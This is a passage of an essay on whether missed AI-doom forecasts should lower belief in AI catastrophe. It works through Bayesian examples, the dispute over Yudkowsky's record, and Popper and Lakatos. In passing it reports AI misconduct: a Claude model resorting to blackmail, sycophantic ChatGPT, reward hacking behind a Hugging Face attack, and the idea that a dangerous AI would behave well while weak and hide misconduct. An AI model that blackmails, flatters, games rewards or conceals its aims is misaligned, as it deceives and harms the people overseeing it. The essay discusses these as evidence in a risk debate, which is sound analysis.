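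A quiet period lowers the estimate much less for someone who was nearly certain. One of Stop AI's organisers put the chance of extinction above 99 per cent. Starting from exactly 99, the same three and a half years would lower the estimate only to about 98. Someone who was completely certain wouldn't lower it at all. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes. In one story, Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon has a pearl inside, and people smash them one after another. Each empty bust makes him more hopeful about the next, and none makes him doubt that the pearl exists. He turns out to be right, as the pearl is in the last bust. But a real forecaster who grows more alarmed with every quiet year, and never any less sure, probably started out too confident.

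A proponent who doesn't know the level at which AI becomes dangerous can still name a range, and METR's time horizon is a convenient scale for it. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, that it would happen soon after AI passed the dangerous level, and that the level is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten doublings of the time horizon. The drawers are now doublings instead of years. His estimate should fall to 33 per cent after five harmless doublings, 17 per cent after eight, and zero after ten.

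How long this takes depends on the speed of progress. At one doubling every four months, the figure Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026, five doublings take 20 months. If progress stopped altogether, a quiet decade would give him no evidence about how dangerous stronger AI would be. So a quiet year should lower the estimate more when AI is improving fast. This supports the critics, but they rarely argue it, perhaps because many of them are reluctant to admit that AI is improving fast.

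But fast progress also opens any dangerous drawers sooner. At three doublings a year, he starts with a 15 per cent estimate for a catastrophe in the coming year. After 20 months without one, that estimate has risen to 20 per cent, even though his estimate of the chance that one will ever happen has fallen by a third.

Some proponents already have a suitable capability level, the Superhuman AI Researcher that the forecasters at AI Futures Project expect in 2027. If they also said that serious danger begins at this level, and how soon they would expect it to show, outsiders could put both numbers into the formula and check. *AI 2027* suggests a délay of some years, since its catastrophe comes around 2030, after AI has taken over the research. Anyone who finds that story plausible shouldn't be much reassured if 2028 passes without catastrophe, but should be a good deal less worried if such an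 AI does arrive in 2027 and humans are still alive and in control in 2033.

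## Does a missed date count against the danger or only against the forecaster?

When a forecaster misses a date, people should usually trust him a little less. If they believed in the danger because he said so, they should also worry less about it. But the missed date doesn't weaken an argument they could check for themselves, unless he used one of its premises to predict the date.

Most people who fear AI have reasons of both kinds. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Hinton and many other experts signed. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat and said, "We must take those warnings seriously." He was relying on the experts' authority. That's sensible for someone without time to study machine learning, but his belief loses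 support if the experts turn out to be poor forecasters.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, complain that Guterres made the experts sound more united than they were. They also think that technical knowledge helps less with forecasting AGI than people assume, because such forecasts depend heavily on beliefs about how technology changes over the long run. They note that Hinton has attributed the difference between AI's optimists and pessimists to temperament, and called himself "mildly depressed". If he's right, his opinion about the danger deserves less weight than his explanation of how a neural network works, even before he misses any dates.

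### What two misses do to a listener

Imagine a listener who hears a forecaster warn of an AI catastrophe. She thinks he is equally likely to be careful, in which case he misses half of the dates he gives, or alarmist, in which case he misses 95 per cent of them. If she knew he was careful, she would take his word and put the danger at 30 per cent. If she knew he was alarmist, she would ignore him and go by the arguments alone, which persuade her only as far as 5 per cent. She therefore starts at

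0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 per cent

Now he misses two dates, on unrelated questions. A careful forecaster would miss both with probability 0.5² = 0.25, and an alarmist with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90. So

P(careful | two misses) = (0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 22 per cent

and her estimate of the danger falls to

0.217 × 30 + 0.783 × 5 ≈ 10 per cent

| Independent misses | Chance he is careful | Her estimate of the danger |
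|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 4% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5.0% |

(The quiet years may also lower her estimate directly, by Bayes' rule, and she would have to allow for that separately.)

Critics are right that the forecaster's two missed dates matter, since they have cut the listener's estimate of the danger by about two-fifths. But however many dates he misses, her estimate never falls below 5 per cent, which is what she believed from the arguments alone. The misses can at most convince her that he is an alarmist, who would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, and such a warning is no evidence either way. Her estimate would fall below 5 per cent only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and few forecasters are like that.

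Someone who gives the danger a 5 per cent chance of being real agrees with the objection's conclusion that it is probably unreal, but she does so because the arguments never convinced her. Another person, who found the same arguments convincing enough for 60 per cent, could lose all faith in the forecaster and stay at 60.

In practice, a missed date can also give a listener a little reason to doubt the forecaster's arguments, because hardly anyone checks every step of an argument about AI. If she got the arguments from him, she has probably trusted him on some of the facts and trusted him not to leave out the best objections. If he loses her trust, she should go over the arguments again with somebody who disagrees with him.

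In the same example, a single hit after the two misses would raise the chance that the forecaster is careful from 22 per cent to 73, and her estimate of the danger to 23 per cent, because an alarmist gets only one date in 20 right. A critic who lists a forecaster's misses but leaves out a hit can therefore mislead people badly.

A second missed date counts for less when the same mistake caused both misses. Suppose a forecaster predicted AGI by 2020, moved the date to 2023, and missed that too. If he underestimated how much computing power AGI needs, that mistake probably explains both failures. Perhaps a careful forecaster who has missed the first date has an 80 per cent chance of missing the second, and an alarmist 97 per cent. The second miss then lowers a reader's estimate of the danger only from 13.6 per cent to 12.6. If the first miss made the second certain for both kinds of forecaster,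 the second wouldn't lower the estimate at all.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

The best-documented dispute about a forecaster's record began in June 2022, when Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had long studied the case for AI risk, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), which examined Eliezer Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky had recently written an essay saying that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought the essay contained no substantial new argument and was frightening people because of who wrote it. He had already discussed the arguments for AI risk in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

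The two clearest misses are old predictions by Yudkowsky. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

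A commenter on the post added two more dates from 1999, for nanotechnological war (before 2015) and self-improving AI (about 2020). The four dated statements amount to only two predictions, one about nanotechnology and one about AI. Both came from the same young man within a few years, and both assumed that technology was about to accelerate sharply. For the listener in the example, they would count as between one miss and two, and leave her estimate between 10 and 14 per cent.

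They also don't much resemble Lucy's trick. Yudkowsky, the most famous doomer, has hardly postponed anything. Between 1999 and 2001 he made his predicted date for AI about ten years earlier, and he later stopped giving dates.

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction is a good test of whether a missed date shows that the danger isn't real. The technology he feared didn't arrive, so nobody found out whether it would have been deadly. One commenter still thinks he was right about the danger and wrong only about the timing. The missed date is fair evidence about Yudkowsky as a forecaster, though, because in 2022 he was similarly claiming that another new technology would soon kill everyone.

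Garfinkel used it only as evidence about Yudkowsky. He concluded that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called "extremely high", and he thought that the risk might deserve more attention than any other. His estimate is close to the listener's 5 per cent by coincidence, but he reached it in the same way, by giving Yudkowsky's word no special weight and judging the arguments for himself.

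### The replies

Several people objected that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before about 2003. One compared the nanotechnology essay to embarrassing schoolwork. Another commenter answered that if Yudkowsky gets to disavow his mistakes, so does everyone else, which seems right. The prediction still failed, and disowning it matters only if it shows that he now reasons differently.

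The evidence on that is mixed. Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his youthful errors, and one of his defenders read a passage in them as an admission that he hadn't known how to assign probabilities. Garfinkel thought the essays mostly explained why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about misaligned AI, and found no lesson in them about forecasting. He also pointed out that people in their early twenties usually keep thinking in much the same way as they get older, and that few of them start an institute based on a guess.

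Old misses are weaker evidence than recent ones, but they still count. Suppose the listener thinks there is an even chance that a man's habits at 20 are unrelated to his habits in his forties. After two old misses, the listener would put the chance that he is careful now at 36 per cent instead of 22, and the chance of the danger at about 14 per cent instead of 10.

The complaint about selection is more serious. Garfinkel had said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked. A commenter asked readers to imagine hiring an investigator to find bad things done by Alice, whom everyone considers very moral. He would find some, but readers could conclude little from the list without knowing how hard he had looked and what else she had done. A careful forecaster who gives ten dates and misses half of them on average has a 99 per cent chance of missing at least two, so a critic who searches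 all ten and reports two misses tells the listener almost nothing about the forecaster.

Garfinkel later conceded part of this. He said he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed an impression of Yudkowsky's record and used the examples that came to mind, and that he should have disclosed this. He also called his central thesis "importantly under-supported", because he hadn't really weighed the bad predictions against the reasons for trusting Yudkowsky. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. I think he was entitled to that view, because his two examples were beliefs around which Yudkowsky had organised his working life, not stray remarks picked from hundreds.

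Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's guess of 2020 for AI, arguing that in 1999 almost everyone else would have put the chance of AGI in the 2020s at roughly zero. If AGI does arrive by 2030, Yudkowsky will have missed by up to ten years but still been closer than nearly all of his contemporaries. A count of hits and misses can't show this, which is a good reason to compare a forecaster with other forecasters of the time.

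Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed out that many researchers had since moved towards his view of the danger. Garfinkel replied with the example of someone who, in 2020, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have led most people to raise their own estimates, but those estimates would still have been much closer to zero. The person who cited 50 per cent would deserve credit for noticing a neglected danger, but could still have been worse than others at judging how likely it was.

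The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and still take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the probabilities matter a great deal to people making decisions now. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic has a ten-thousandth of the value it would otherwise have. Pandemic prevention keeps more than half its value if the chance is below 50 per cent. (Shah had the 99.99 figure second-hand, and others guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95.) Ngo and Shah can both be right, since someone can learn a great deal from Yudkowsky's arguments without adopting his probabilities.

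One commenter cited Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, as further support, since he had come to the subject much later than Yudkowsky and was about equally pessimistic. Somebody replied that MIRI would hardly have chosen a director who disagreed. When two people learned their views in the same place, their agreement isn't independent evidence. Similarly, a predicted date that moves twice doesn't count as two independent misses.

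### Premises behind both the date and the danger

A missed date sometimes counts against the danger itself. Fisher and Severini describe an early case. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output doubled at regular intervals, extended the pattern to technology and then to thought, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". He derived both the date and the event from one curve, so once growth departs from that curve, his argument gives no reason to expect the event in 2025 or any other year.

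Arguments about AI have more premises than that, and a missed date affects some of them more than others.

Rapid self-improvement is the factor most likely to affect both the date and the danger. AI that speeds up AI research would bring the date closer. It would also increase the danger, because a system might get beyond human control before anyone had time to correct it. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team would find a few deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion.

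This prediction had no date, but it bears on the danger more than the missed date for nanotechnology does. Garfinkel thought later events had counted against it, because progress had needed huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. Paul Christiano broadly agreed that AI was developing more gradually, and in more places at once, than Yudkowsky had expected, though he thought Hanson's own dates for AI looked bad. Gwern Branwen sided with Yudkowsky, saying that very simple programs, a few dozen lines long, had taken over one field after another, much as Yudkowsky had described.

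They also argued about whether the case for danger had ever needed a fast take-off. In a 2016 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky gave three premises: an AI can be intelligent and have almost any goal, almost any goal gives it a reason to take what people need, and its abilities may grow very quickly. One of his defenders first denied that speed was necessary, then granted that the classic arguments assumed a take-off of ten years or less, but said that a one-week take-off and a one-year take-off were about equally bad.

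Suppose someone puts the danger at 40 per cent if self-improvement is fast and 10 per cent if it is slow, and thinks the two equally likely, which makes 25 per cent overall. Then a predicted date is missed, which was twice as likely to happen if self-improvement is slow as if it is fast. The chance that it is fast falls to one in three, and the overall danger falls to 20 per cent. The estimate falls even if the person never relied on a forecaster to reach it.

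Kokotajlo and his colleagues' postponement of December 2025 was of this kind, because they had come to expect AI to speed up research less. Anyone whose fear depended on rapid self-improvement should have become slightly less worried. The forecasters began moving their dates earlier again in April 2026, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing so fast. They moved them earlier still in November, because METR had reported that AI was helping far more than they expected. That should have made the same person more worried again. Critics who welcomed the postponement as evidence should also count the November revision.

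Continued gains from scale matter more to the date. Companies have improved their models largely by training them with more computing power and data, and many forecasts assume that this will keep working. If it stops, those forecasts will be wrong about the date, and if nobody finds another method, AGI may never come, in which case there would be no danger. But the concern is about what happens if companies do build such AI, and a slowdown is little evidence about that. Fisher and Severini quote the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 was surer that superhuman AI would come than of how it would, and called the method "not important".

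A delay can also reduce the danger by giving researchers more time to find safeguards. If AGI comes in 2045 instead of 2030, they will have 15 more years to work on controlling it, and they may succeed. This argument is sound, but critics seldom make it, perhaps because it depends on someone funding the research.

A missed date is not evidence against the third premise, that it's hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend. People who base their concern on that premise can fairly repeat Russell's reply about imminence. A commenter who had joined MIRI recalled that MIRI usually summarized its view by saying that the risk was high even though AGI was not imminent, because the safety work might take decades. Someone who holds that view should pay attention to whether companies' models do what their makers want, and can mostly ignore missed dates.

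### A forecaster who won't give dates

The opposite complaint about Yudkowsky is that he no longer makes predictions anyone can score. A commenter on Garfinkel's post quoted him calling the naming of particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Yudkowsky feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. The commenter thought this dismissed the whole practice of forecasting, in which other people publish their predictions and accept the embarrassment when they fail.

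Critics blame him both for the dates he gave and for later giving none, but the two complaints support different conclusions. The early dates are evidence that he was an unreliable forecaster around the year 2000, while his later silence leaves people with little evidence about how reliable he has become. In the example, a forecaster who never gives dates leaves the listener at 17.5 per cent. He avoids the two misses that would have lowered her estimate to 10 per cent, but he also gives up the chance of a hit, which would have raised it to 28.

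He has made some statements about timing. Commenters mention one that AGI would come well before 2050, which people will eventually be able to check. They also recall that he expected computers to master the board game Go later than Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher, expected, so he doesn't always choose the earliest date. One commenter says he has claimed to be about six years ahead of Metaculus without publishing the predictions that would show it.

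He is almost certain of the outcome but refuses to put numbers on the timing, which is odd. If his stated probabilities about the year would be worse than his intuitions, his stated probabilities about extinction might be too. His best answer is that outcomes can be easier to predict than dates. For example, people can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing on which move. But they can do so because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, and nobody has yet faced a superintelligence. His confidence therefore has to come from the arguments, and he has no record of recent dated predictions that would justify taking his word for people who find those arguments weaker than he does.

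## When is moving a date honest revision, and when is it evasion?

A forecaster who never moves her dates is making a mistake. Suppose she gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2032, and then 2027 ends without it. Half of her forecast has gone. Of the other half, 30 points were on the years 2028 to 2032 and 20 on later years or never, so her new figure for the end of 2032 has to be

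30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60 per cent

Her median date also moves. If she had spread the 30 points evenly, each year from 2028 to 2032 now has a 12 per cent chance, and the total reaches 50 per cent early in 2032. A newspaper could accurately report that she had moved her AGI forecast back by four years, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

If she now says 40 per cent by 2032, she has changed her mind, and people can reasonably ask her why. But they should also ask why if she says 80 per cent again. Going back up from 60 to 80 is justified only if she has seen something that makes AGI look closer. Otherwise, she has failed to account for 2027 passing without AGI.

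How far a year without AGI moves a forecaster's median date depends on how she spreads her probability over time. If she spreads it evenly over the next 20 years, her median starts ten years away and moves six months later with each year that passes without AGI. If she puts a lot of it on the next year or two and leaves the rest in a long tail, one such year can move her median by several years. Critics therefore need to see the whole forecast before they complain about the size of a delay.

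### Always ten years away

The joke that AGI is always ten years away describes a coherent forecast. Suppose AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 6.7 per cent chance of arriving each year. The median arrival date is then ten years off, because 0.933^10 is about 0.5. If a year passes without AGI, the chance for the next year is still 6.7 per cent, so the median is still ten years off. Someone who holds this view can say "ten years" in 2030, 2040 and 2050 without contradicting herself.

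She would be lucky to get the opportunity, though. On her view there was only an even chance of ten quiet years, and the chance of thirty was

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 in 8

Those thirty years count against her view if they were more likely on some other view. Suppose a listener starts at even odds between her view and one on which AGI has a 1 per cent chance each year. Thirty quiet years had a 74 per cent chance on the second view, so the listener should now give her view only 14 per cent. His own median date for AGI was 23 years away when he started, and after thirty quiet years it is about 54 years away. It has moved by roughly two years for every year that passed. This is what happens when someone allows for being wrong about the yearly chance and then learns from the wait, even though it looks shifty.

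Repeated short-term predictions can be discredited much sooner than long-term ones. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), points out that Elon Musk has predicted about seven times since 2018 that Teslas would drive themselves within roughly a year. Even if he gave each prediction only a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of seven misses in a row was 1 in 128. A forecaster who keeps saying "ten years" would need seventy years to build up an equally bad record. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was no closer in January 2026 than in December 2022, but if his forecast implied the same chance of AGI each year, three years without it were more likely than not, so they hardly count against him.

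### Which way will the next revision go?

A reasonable person can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction. If she is sure that next year she'll think AGI by 2032 less likely, she already has a reason to think so and should lower her estimate today. Some statisticians and philosophers call this the conservation of expected evidence. Her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one.

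The forecaster who started at 80 per cent by 2032 obeys this rule. There was a 50 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, which would take her to 100, and a 50 per cent chance that it wouldn't, which would take her to 60:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

The rule applies to probabilities but not to median dates, a difference critics often overlook. A forecaster who gives AGI a 6.7 per cent chance of arriving each year expects about 14 years in 15 to pass without it, and she knows that each of those years will push her median slightly later. So even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually postpone her date repeatedly before AGI arrives, and anyone who checks her record before then will see only postponements.

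A critic looking for bias should first subtract the delay that comes from time passing without the predicted event. An unbiased forecaster's remaining changes should not be predictably earlier or later on average. If each is equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in a row towards later dates is 1 in 32. Such a run would be suspicious, but a critic who searches the records of forty forecasters should expect to find about one by chance. An honest forecaster may also make many small changes in one direction if she occasionally makes a big one in the other.

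During 2025, the Metaculus forecast for AGI slipped three years, from 2030 to 2033. The forum post's author jokingly calculated that at that rate the forecast would reach 2057 by 2033, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was ridiculous. Anyone who believed the trend would continue should have concluded immediately that AGI was never coming, since the date would recede faster than time passes. But the underlying complaint has some merit. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year, the passage of a year would move the forecast back by only one year, so the Metaculus forecasters needed a reason for the other two.

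### The charge of evasion

The author mainly fears what believers in imminent AGI will do when the investment boom collapses. They might keep moving the date, as Musk does, or declare their failed predictions "essentially correct", as the author says the futurist Ray Kurzweil often does. The author suggests they might use the excuse that AI was on the expected path all along but safety measures held it back.

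The author's example is Amodei. After his deadline for AI to write 90 per cent of code passed, he said that this was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When pressed, he said it was true "on many teams, not uniformly, everywhere". This is worse than moving the date, because a forecaster who moves a date at least admits missing the first one.

The author also makes a prediction with no deadline. The post says there is very probably an AI bubble, but nobody can predict when a bubble will pop, and this one might last six months or three years. That's a respectable position, but doomers say almost exactly the same thing about catastrophe.

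In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, the blogger behind Internet of Bugs writes that when doomers are wrong, "they just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct", and that no possible evidence would change their predictions. The blogger's example is Kokotajlo's remark that his dates had been later than 2027 from the start and were now a bit later still. This is a poor example because the remark about his original dates was true, and because a forecaster who lengthens his timeline has changed a prediction.

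The blogger's argument about definitions is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence both as AI that beats every human at almost every mental task and as AI smarter than humanity collectively. A chess program beats every human at chess, but it took many people many years to think of building one. Someone who predicts "superintelligence by 2035" without choosing between these definitions can pick whichever is convenient when 2035 arrives.

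Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize make the most damaging version of the charge, which doesn't rely on dates. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about today's weaker systems. They call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable".

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of saying, each time the evidence seemed to go against them, that their theory had always allowed for it. The two men had been making their arguments since well before language models existed. According to the critics, they didn't foresee such models, or that AI this good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. The critics think the result is the same whether the two men were reinterpreting their old claims or the claims were vague enough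 to fit anything, and they call the method "more theology than science".

### The replies

Barnett and colleagues pointed out in the Mechanize essay that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter called S.K. replied that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. This is a good reply, because if even a dangerous AI would behave well while it was weak, good behaviour from weak AI doesn't show that it is safe. But S.K. also concedes much of the charge of unfalsifiability, since on this view watching today's models for plots can't test the theory.

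S.K. responds poorly to the accusation of explaining everything afterwards. S.K. should have answered it with a prediction that Yudkowsky or Soares had made beforehand, but instead says that nobody knows of a goal that a powerful AI could safely pursue to the limit. That may be true, but it doesn't address the accusation.

The two sides also disagree about what cases of bad behaviour show. Yudkowsky and Soares list six, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users absurdly, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what we would expect if AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are thoroughly human, so the list supports a theory of human drives instead. S.K. points to GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is rare in people.

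Both theories look weak here. Barnett and colleagues fitted "human drives" to the list after the fact, which is what they accuse their opponents of doing with "alien drives". People have done so many awful things that almost any misconduct by an AI will have a human precedent.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because companies repeatedly trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies. But Barnett and colleagues are right that weak evidence still counts. Suppose a model with bad motives has a 5 per cent chance of doing something alarming in its first month, and a model with good motives has a 1 per cent chance. An alarming incident multiplies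 the odds of bad motives by five. A month without one multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat misconduct as much stronger evidence than friendliness, but they still have to give friendliness some weight.

Defenders of the concern also say that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to the optimists, because if both sides expect the same events until superintelligence exists, nothing before then can favour either view. They're right, so nobody can infer that AI is safe from the fact that the doomers' view can't be tested. The charge is a better reason to doubt people's confidence than to dismiss the concern. If no evidence so far separates the two views, a person who is 95 per cent sure of either got most of that certainty from something other than observation. Careful reasoning can supply some of it, as it does for mathematicians, but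 the arguments about AI are far from proofs.

A theory that predicts an outcome should usually also predict the steps toward it. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where in the sky to look for it next month. An exception is radioactive decay. A physicist can't say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but she can be practically certain that it will do so within an hour. The doomers would like to be in the physicist's position. But she has said how long to wait, and if the atom hasn't decayed after an hour, she has to explain why.

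### Two tests from the philosophy of science

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. When an observation contradicts a theory, its supporters can nearly always save it by adding an assumption. Popper accepted additions that made the theory easier to test and objected to those that merely protected it, which he called ad hoc. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Supposing a planet that no telescope could ever see would have been ad hoc.

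Amodei's restatement fails this test. His original forecast ruled out a world in which people still wrote most code. The later version is true if AI writes most of the code on many teams at AI companies, so it rules out much less.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls a radical revision of Popper's criterion. He thought every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples", so scientists can't abandon one whenever something goes wrong. He looked instead at research programmes, in which scientists protect a core idea and keep adjusting the assumptions around it. An adjustment is progressive if the new version makes unexpected predictions and at least some of them come true. *Science as Successful Prediction* gives his condition as "corroborated excess empirical content" over the earlier theory or a rival. A programme is degenerating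 if it only ever adjusts to accommodate its failures.

The return of Halley's comet, one of Lakatos's favourite successes according to LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, involved a postponed date. Edmond Halley had expected the comet back around the end of 1758. That November the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay its closest approach to the sun until about the middle of April 1759, give or take a month. The comet made that approach on 13 March. Clairaut's postponement is accepted as honest revision because he gave a reason for the delay, named a new date and was roughly right.

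In December 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters postponed their predictions because they had come to expect that AI would speed up AI research less. This was an honest revision, and it does well on Popper's test. The new assumption did more than protect the old forecast, because it also implied that the speed-up would stay modest, which could be shown to be false. If METR is right about the much larger speed-up it reported in November 2026, that prediction failed and the revision made the forecast worse, so it does badly on Lakatos's test.

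The forecasters' newest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which could give them an excuse much like the one anticipated in the forum post. But they stated this condition beforehand, and outsiders can check whether a slowdown took place. If the companies stop training for a few weeks and the forecasters later blame that pause for missing by two years, they will deserve the suspicion expressed in the post.

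Lakatos's approach is more favorable to the concern than the Internet of Bugs blogger would like. Under it, people can keep the core claim that much more capable AI would be dangerous without better safeguards while revising their dates, but they must also sometimes predict something new. The break-ins of 2026 look like a success for Hinton's prediction about control, but Barnett and colleagues could also count them in their favor. Their list of the most plausible future risks included reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. That describes the motive for the Hugging Face attack fairly well.

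Barnett and colleagues expect companies to fix such problems by releasing models, watching them and correcting them, as they say OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to stop working once an AI is strong enough to resist correction. If similar misconduct becomes more serious over the next few generations of models despite the fixes, that will count against Barnett and colleagues. If it fades, that should count against Yudkowsky and Soares. They may be tempted to reply that the models have learned to hide it, and they could be right, but they would need to say what evidence of hiding they expect someone to find.

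### *When Prophecy Fails*

Many people think *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, settled the question of what believers do when a predicted date passes. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had announced that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The three psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences. No saucer came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and her followers, who had previously avoided publicity, rushed to tell the newspapers. The book concludes that committed believers who support one another respond to failure by believing as firmly as before and recruiting harder.

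Thomas Kelly, a political scientist, read Festinger's newly unsealed papers and disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025). He found that the group had been recruiting energetically for months before the date. Charles Laughead, Martin's most important follower, had sent a letter about the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in a UFO magazine from September 1954. The book also treats similar events differently. Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book includes this in a period of little recruiting. About two weeks later, after one saucer had already failed to appear, she spent an hour and a half doing the same with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of her recruiting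 technique.

The researchers also helped produce what they reported. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged this. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and spoke about having given up nearly everything for his beliefs, saying "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

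Belief in that message lasted only days, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly reports that none of them defends the prophecy. Other researchers mostly found that failed prophecies weakened the groups they studied. Kelly thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, partly because surviving groups are much easier to find and study than collapsed ones.

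The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs afterwards. Gulyas also thinks that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, survives the flaws in this one study. In an online discussion of *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, a commenter who claimed no expertise suspected Kelly of overselling the discrepancies. The commenter added that, on Kelly's account, the psychologists saw their own prediction fail and then campaigned successfully to spread it, which would make them a better example of their theory than Martin was.

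Kelly describes Martin as recanting, but Martin's statement reads at least as much like an attempt to redefine the prophecy. Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". That is the Kurzweil-style reaction the forum post describes, and it is probably the most useful part of the story for judging AI forecasters. When a forecaster says a prediction came true in a looser sense, people should compare the new wording with the old.

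The famous part of the story, in which failure strengthens the believers' faith, is now poor evidence to cite against doomers. Martin's case shows that people may drop a failed date and keep their wider beliefs, as Yudkowsky did with his early predictions, not that they cling to the date. Doing so is reasonable if the wider beliefs have support that the failure didn't undermine. Yudkowsky has arguments that other people can examine, whereas Martin relied on further messages she attributed to the aliens who had wrongly predicted the flood.

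## Do failed doomsdays of the past make this one less likely?

Dorothy Martin's flood is one of a great many failed predictions of the end of the world. Some critics argue from all these failures instead of from the record of AI forecasters. The failures are a good reason to start with a low estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. How low it should be depends on which past alarms resemble this one, and most of the usual examples don't resemble it much.

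An October headline on The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) called "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest catch cries. Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, made the same point at the roundtable where Kevin Roose complained about crying wolf, saying that everything "from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world at some point". Il Foglio's *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026) made it a joke. Its columnist spent the summer reading that everyone would soon die of the heat. When the weather cooled, the Silicon Valley defectors turned up to say that everyone would soon die of AI, "as if they'd agreed to take over from one another".

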